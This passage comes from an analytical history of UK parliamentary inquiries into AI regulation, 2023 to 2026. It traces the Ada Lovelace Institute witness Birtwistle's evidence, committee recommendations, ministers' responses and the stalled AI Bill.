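The committee's recommendation on safety testing comes much closer. The committee wanted the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in November 2023 to evaluate advanced models, to work out what the mandatory tests should cover. The government would have powers to suspend a model's release, or order its recall if it posed a credible threat to public safety. These powers would apply to the model whatever its customers did with it. But they would not cover a less powerful model that gave unfair results in recruitment, for example.

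The committee did not cite the institute in its case for testing. The committee argued that voluntary agreements were too fragile, because a company's leaders could change overnight, as the recent upheaval at OpenAI had shown, and because the UK had no such agreements with Chinese companies. It also noted that large technology companies had led many of the calls for testing. It was also concerned about models that can plan and carry out tasks using external tools. Birtwistle had raised the same concern at the end of his evidence, but the committee cited an American research centre instead.

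The report addressed two of his other points less fully. For issues outside any regulator's remit, it recommended only that the central functions provide guidance. Its chapter on the White Paper did not mention the "due regard" duty or his proposal that regulators should report to Parliament.

### The government's response and the debate

Michelle Donelan, still the Secretary of State, replied in April 2024. Ministers came closest to agreeing with the institute on liability. Donelan (2024) reported early findings that businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks that arose further up the supply chain, which they could not fully understand or reduce. Existing law also made it hard to hold developers to account for some of those risks. Birtwistle had told the committee much the same, but Donelan attributed the findings to the government's own work with regulators and legal experts.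 Webster and Ostmann had also described the problem, so the similarity does not show that the institute persuaded ministers.

The government promised to review gaps in regulators' powers before making any changes, as techUK had wanted. On funding, Donelan pointed to the £10 million that ministers had already announced for regulators and accepted that it would not solve everything. The central team that assesses AI risks was operating, but the formal arrangements for coordinating regulators were still not in place more than a year after the White Paper. Donelan agreed that developers of the most capable systems would eventually need binding rules, but set no date and did not commit the government to mandatory tests.

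Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, replied on 2 May that she was pleased the government agreed with the committee's overall approach but wanted more in several areas (Stowell, 2024). UK Parliament's press notice, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, highlighted copyright and market competition. Both had been major subjects of the inquiry, but Birtwistle had not given evidence on them.

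Labour had taken office by the time peers debated the report on 21 November 2024. Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. These would build on the voluntary commitments companies had made at Bletchley and later at the Seoul summit. Birtwistle had proposed this sequence of voluntary commitments followed by binding requirements a year earlier. Existing regulators would continue to deal with AI use in each sector. Hansard does not record Vallance mentioning the institute.

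The plan would have put new legal obligations on upstream developers, but Vallance said it would concentrate on the systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today". That would do little for a regulator worried about a model already in use. He also said the Bill would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. However, he said the existing voluntary arrangement for safety testing was the correct one, although the committee had recommended making testing mandatory. If testing remained voluntary, a developer could still refuse to let the AI Safety Institute examine its model.

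## The Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry, from 2025

By October 2025, more than a year after taking office, Labour had still not consulted on the binding rules it had promised for developers of the most powerful models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had opened an inquiry in July into whether existing law protected people's rights as AI use spread. It stopped taking written evidence on 5 September, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Birtwistle sat on the first panel of its first public hearing, on 29 October, with Sarah Kiden, who studies how non-experts understand AI, and Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist who presents a BBC radio series on the subject. Katherine Holden of techUK had spoken for industry in 2023, but nobody on this panel did, so most of the objections came from the MPs and peers.

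### The government's record

Lord Alton, who was chairing, asked how concerned the committee should be about the UK's position. Birtwistle replied that AI was regulated in the UK, but "only incidentally and not well", according to the uncorrected transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that outside safety fields such as medicine, very few rules applied to developing, hosting, selling or buying AI. The gaps he had described in 2023, in areas such as recruitment and benefits administration, were still there.

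He called the government's public position "uncritical and deregulatory" and listed the decisions behind that judgement:

- The government's AI opportunities plan set out large ambitions for the use of AI, with little on risk and nothing on human rights.
- Ministers had asked regulators to explain how they would support economic growth, and aimed to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25%.
- The Data (Use and Access) Act made it easier to take automated decisions about people without their consent.
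- The AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute and had dropped algorithmic bias from its agenda.
- A former Amazon executive had taken over as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which later dropped its investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI.

Ministers' statements support parts of this list. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told peers that the government wrote to 19 regulators in January 2026 asking for plans to enable safe innovation with AI (Hansard, 2026). When Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described the AI Security Institute's work, he mentioned cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control, but not bias (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

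The point about the competition authority is weaker. Birtwistle called the Microsoft case a merger, but Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, not merged with it. The order of events also does not show that the new chair caused the authority to drop the case. By June 2026 the authority was imposing binding requirements on Google's search business. Lord Black told peers this was a sign that proportionate regulation does not drive technology companies away.

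Birtwistle's word "deregulatory" is also a fairer description of ministers' priorities than of everything they were doing. Later in the hearing, he himself said that the government was about to consult on regulating facial recognition, which it did that December.

### Whether to wait

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked whether it was better to regulate under uncertainty or to wait and risk acting too late. Kiden had already quoted another academic's remark that it is sometimes good to be second.

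Birtwistle argued that people knew enough about AI to regulate it. He said researchers had studied current risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions and loss of privacy, well enough to leave little reasonable doubt about their existence or causes. He considered extreme risks, such as damage to critical infrastructure, less certain, but said governments should prepare for them anyway.

He also argued that Parliament could legislate without starting with a heavy rulebook. It could begin with duties it would need to impose in any case, such as transparency from the largest companies. It could pass a framework Bill, which sets up institutions and lets them write detailed standards later, as the Automated Vehicles Act had done for driverless cars. Or it could create reserve powers to withdraw products from the UK market, so that companies would not necessarily face a new hurdle before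 launch.

This answers Swayne well, but people can know that a risk exists without knowing how to test for it. Kiden told the committee that even technical researchers did not know what a good metric for safety would be. That is a serious problem for the pre-market requirements Birtwistle also wanted, since a regulator needs some standard to judge a product against. It matters much less for transparency, because a company can disclose how it trained and tested a model before anyone has agreed on a standard.

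The drawback of a framework Bill is that Parliament has to approve the powers before it sees the rules, and a minister who loses interest may never write them.

### Benefits and excessive caution

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, asked several times for an example of AI protecting human rights, and suggested that it might remove barriers for disabled people. Kiden preferred to ask whether a given use would infringe rights, and talked about the risk that software would misjudge the ages of asylum seekers. Fong thought a good example must exist but could not think of one. Nobody asked Birtwistle, and he did not volunteer an answer. To decide how much to restrict AI, the committee needs to know what benefits might be lost, and the panel told it almost nothing about them.

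Lord Sewell, a Conservative peer, argued against caution more directly. People who read every warning about a medicine might never take it, he said, so perhaps the country should take some risks and trust that things would be "well on the night". Birtwistle replied that people trust medicines, planes and food because safety regimes have given them good reason to. A patient can accept a risk because somebody has measured it and a professional has weighed it against the benefit. He added that well-resourced regulators could tell a business that something in a grey area was acceptable, and said small companies were asking for this in Brussels.

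His example was police facial recognition, where the *Bridges* judgment had left forces unsure what they could lawfully do. Sewell pointed out that the Metropolitan Police had praised the technology's results at the carnival. Birtwistle answered that many other forces were more nervous in private and wanted national policy to settle the human rights questions. The committee could not check what police had said privately, but unclear law plausibly discourages cautious forces more than a confident one like the Met.

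Baroness Kennedy, a Labour peer, asked who should be responsible when one company creates an algorithm, another adapts it and a third makes the profit. Birtwistle repeated his 2023 argument that regulators could not look upstream, and said that an organisation using a model often could not audit it for bias. He suggested changing liability rules and using public procurement, as well as regulation, to make developers manage the risk.

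He also made an argument he had not put to the earlier committees. Governments often protect people by regulating other people. For instance, they license drivers and doctors and give them reasons to look after those who depend on them. A system that does the same work without a person in the role cannot be licensed in the same way, so it falls outside this arrangement. He thought this mattered most for newer risks, such as manipulation by a chatbot or psychological dependence on one.

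### Public attitudes and redress

Birtwistle told the committee that 72% of people in the institute's research chose regulation as what would most increase their comfort with AI, up ten points in two years. This is consistent with the 62% in the institute's earlier survey with the Alan Turing Institute. If each survey reached at least 1,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about four points. The rise is therefore probably real, provided the question and the sampling stayed the same.

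Fong then gave the same 72% figure when describing an Oxford Internet Institute survey of more than 3,700 people. He had probably mixed up two surveys, and the figure should be counted only once.

The question is limited evidence for a new law, because a person can say that regulation would be reassuring without knowing what the law already requires or what a new one would cost. Birtwistle said that new polling due the next month had asked people to choose between aims, and that they put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gains and the speed of innovation.

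Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited two of the institute's findings to peers in June 2026. According to Hansard, he said that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and that 48% rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries. Support for regulation is therefore very broad in principle, but people are less united when a question mentions competition from abroad.

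On redress, Birtwistle relied on legal analysis that the institute had commissioned from AWO. The firm examined how people can enforce their data protection and human rights. Birtwistle said it found that these routes would not work "in most cases for most people", because claims are expensive and unlikely to succeed. This is a judgement about the law rather than a count of failed claims.

He dated the study to about 18 months before the hearing, but the institute had already drawn on AWO's work in July 2023. Either way, the study came before the Data (Use and Access) Act, which he expected to make the problem worse by allowing more automated decisions.

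Fong illustrated the legal argument with two cases. A language model had generated a false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children, along with his real home town and the children's roughly correct ages. He got little response from the company and took legal action. Jess Smith, a Paralympian born without part of one arm, found that an image tool kept adding the missing part, and its maker could offer her very little help. These cases show how little a company may do for one complainant, but neither tests AWO's conclusion about British law.

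Birtwistle promised the committee more evidence within weeks. The institute was about to publish one report on the effects of AI assistants, including those that people use as companions, and another on the legal protections for their users, which he said were "very few". A report on liability was due in November, along with the new polling. Alton asked him to make sure the committee's special adviser had all the survey evidence.

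### Two requests and the committee's answer

At the end of the hearing, Alton asked each witness what they would recommend to the government. Fong proposed sandboxes, where companies could try out AI under close supervision. Kiden wanted technologists and policymakers to work together from the design stage. Birtwistle wanted a system that made the companies building AI manage its risks, through requirements before release, standards and powers to remove products from the market. He also wanted existing regulators to have the money and powers to deal with AI in their own fields.

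The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 14 September, after ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 formal recommendations. The committee also outlined the report in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

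| Subject | Birtwistle, October 2025 | Committee, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Should have to manage the risks they are best placed to manage | Due diligence duties along the whole supply chain, graded by role and risk |
| Before release | Requirements and standards | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
| After release | Powers to remove products from the market | A regulator able to withdraw systems |
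| Transparency | A duty Parliament could introduce early | Mandatory, including notice when AI significantly affects people |
| Regulators | Money and powers for the existing ones | A single independent AI body, set up by law |
| Bans | Did not ask for any | Bans on some uses, and on very powerful AI that risks widespread, serious harm |

The committee's position on developers is very close to Birtwistle's first request, even in its wording. He had asked for a system that "incentivises those who are best able to manage the risk". The committee wrote in its summary that preventing harm should be the job of "those who are best able to do so". It complained that large developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to weaker companies that use their systems.

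The resemblance may reflect the Institute's influence, but the idea is common. DeepMind had suggested a version of it to the Commons science committee in 2022, and the human rights committee's summary does not name the witnesses who persuaded the committee.

Birtwistle had asked the committee to strengthen the existing regulatory system, but the committee wanted a new body to take complaints, monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The institute had made similar suggestions in 2023, for a backstop regulator and an AI ombudsman.

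A new body could deal with uses of AI that no regulator covers, but it would compete with existing regulators for money and scarce specialists. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that regulators had told the committee in February that they needed closer cooperation and more funding. They have an interest in saying so, but their evidence supports Birtwistle's view that new legal powers would achieve little without money to use them.

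Of the committee's proposals, the bans go furthest beyond what Birtwistle had asked for. He had criticised software that tries to infer emotions or truthfulness, saying it was harmful whether or not it worked, and the committee proposed banning emotional inference. It also proposed banning companies from developing or providing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence that could cause very serious harm, for example by evading human control. At the October hearing, Fong had called general intelligence a distraction from present risks, and Birtwistle had concentrated on systems already in use.

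### What happened to the AI Bill

The government had already promised a narrower version of the Bill the committee asked for. In the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers said they would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Birtwistle told the committee in October 2025 that the consultation had reportedly been delayed until the new year. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI regulation Bill.

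It did contain a Bill to make regulators support growth, with powers to create sandboxes across the economy. So of the October panel's proposals, Fong's came closest to government policy, although sandboxes were already in the 2023 White Paper. Fong wanted them mainly to contain mistakes, while ministers wanted them to help get new products to market.

Peers debated the missing Bill on 4 June. Lord Holmes, a Conservative who wanted one law for all sectors, quoted the institute's criticism that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Lord Young, another Conservative, answered that more red tape would favour large companies that could afford compliance departments. Baroness Harding, who had questioned Birtwistle at the Lords hearing in 2023, wanted a commission to study the moral and social questions before anyone legislated.

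Lloyd said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, because regulators understood the risks in their own sectors. Lord Harper asked why the government had changed its mind since 2024, and she gave the same reason. It is a good argument for the sectoral approach, but the 2024 promise concerned developers, and most sector regulators have no power over them.

Holmes then asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator, a question about coverage that the institute had raised before. According to Hansard, Lloyd replied that consistency was not always the most important aim, but did not say who would regulate recruitment, for example.

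Narayan gave a fuller defence on 8 July, when Charlie Maynard, a member of the Business and Trade Committee, asked why the AI Security Institute had no legal power to demand models before their release. Narayan said the UK was the only country outside the United States able to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK had won this "very tenuous" access through its expertise, without legislation, and he wanted to judge any change by whether it would preserve that access. He did not rule out putting the institute on a statutory footing. He conceded that the UK could not stop a company releasing a model, and argued that the open spread of capable Chinese models would limit the value of such a power.

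This is a reasonable argument for caution about tests before release, but it is less convincing against duties on models already on sale, since a developer that refused to comply could lose its British customers. Kiden had given the committee an example of such pressure: Apple adopted a common charging socket after the EU required it. But the EU is a much larger market than the UK, so British ministers may have less leverage.

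By the autumn Andy Burnham was Prime Minister, and the government was struggling to agree how far AI rules should go, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. In October it moved closer to Birtwistle's first request. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers could choose not to use this power over upstream developers, whereas Birtwistle wanted developers to have standing obligations.

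The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply to the human rights committee. Ten campaigners and academics complained to Burnham in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, and asked for a Bill much like the committee's. The institute did not sign, but the letter links to the institute's survey of public attitudes as evidence of support.

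On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and called on other countries to agree, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Ministers now want international agreement on safeguards before they introduce a dedicated AI law, and hope to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure it, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Under that plan, the timing of a British AI Bill depends partly on other governments, which Westminster select committees cannot question.
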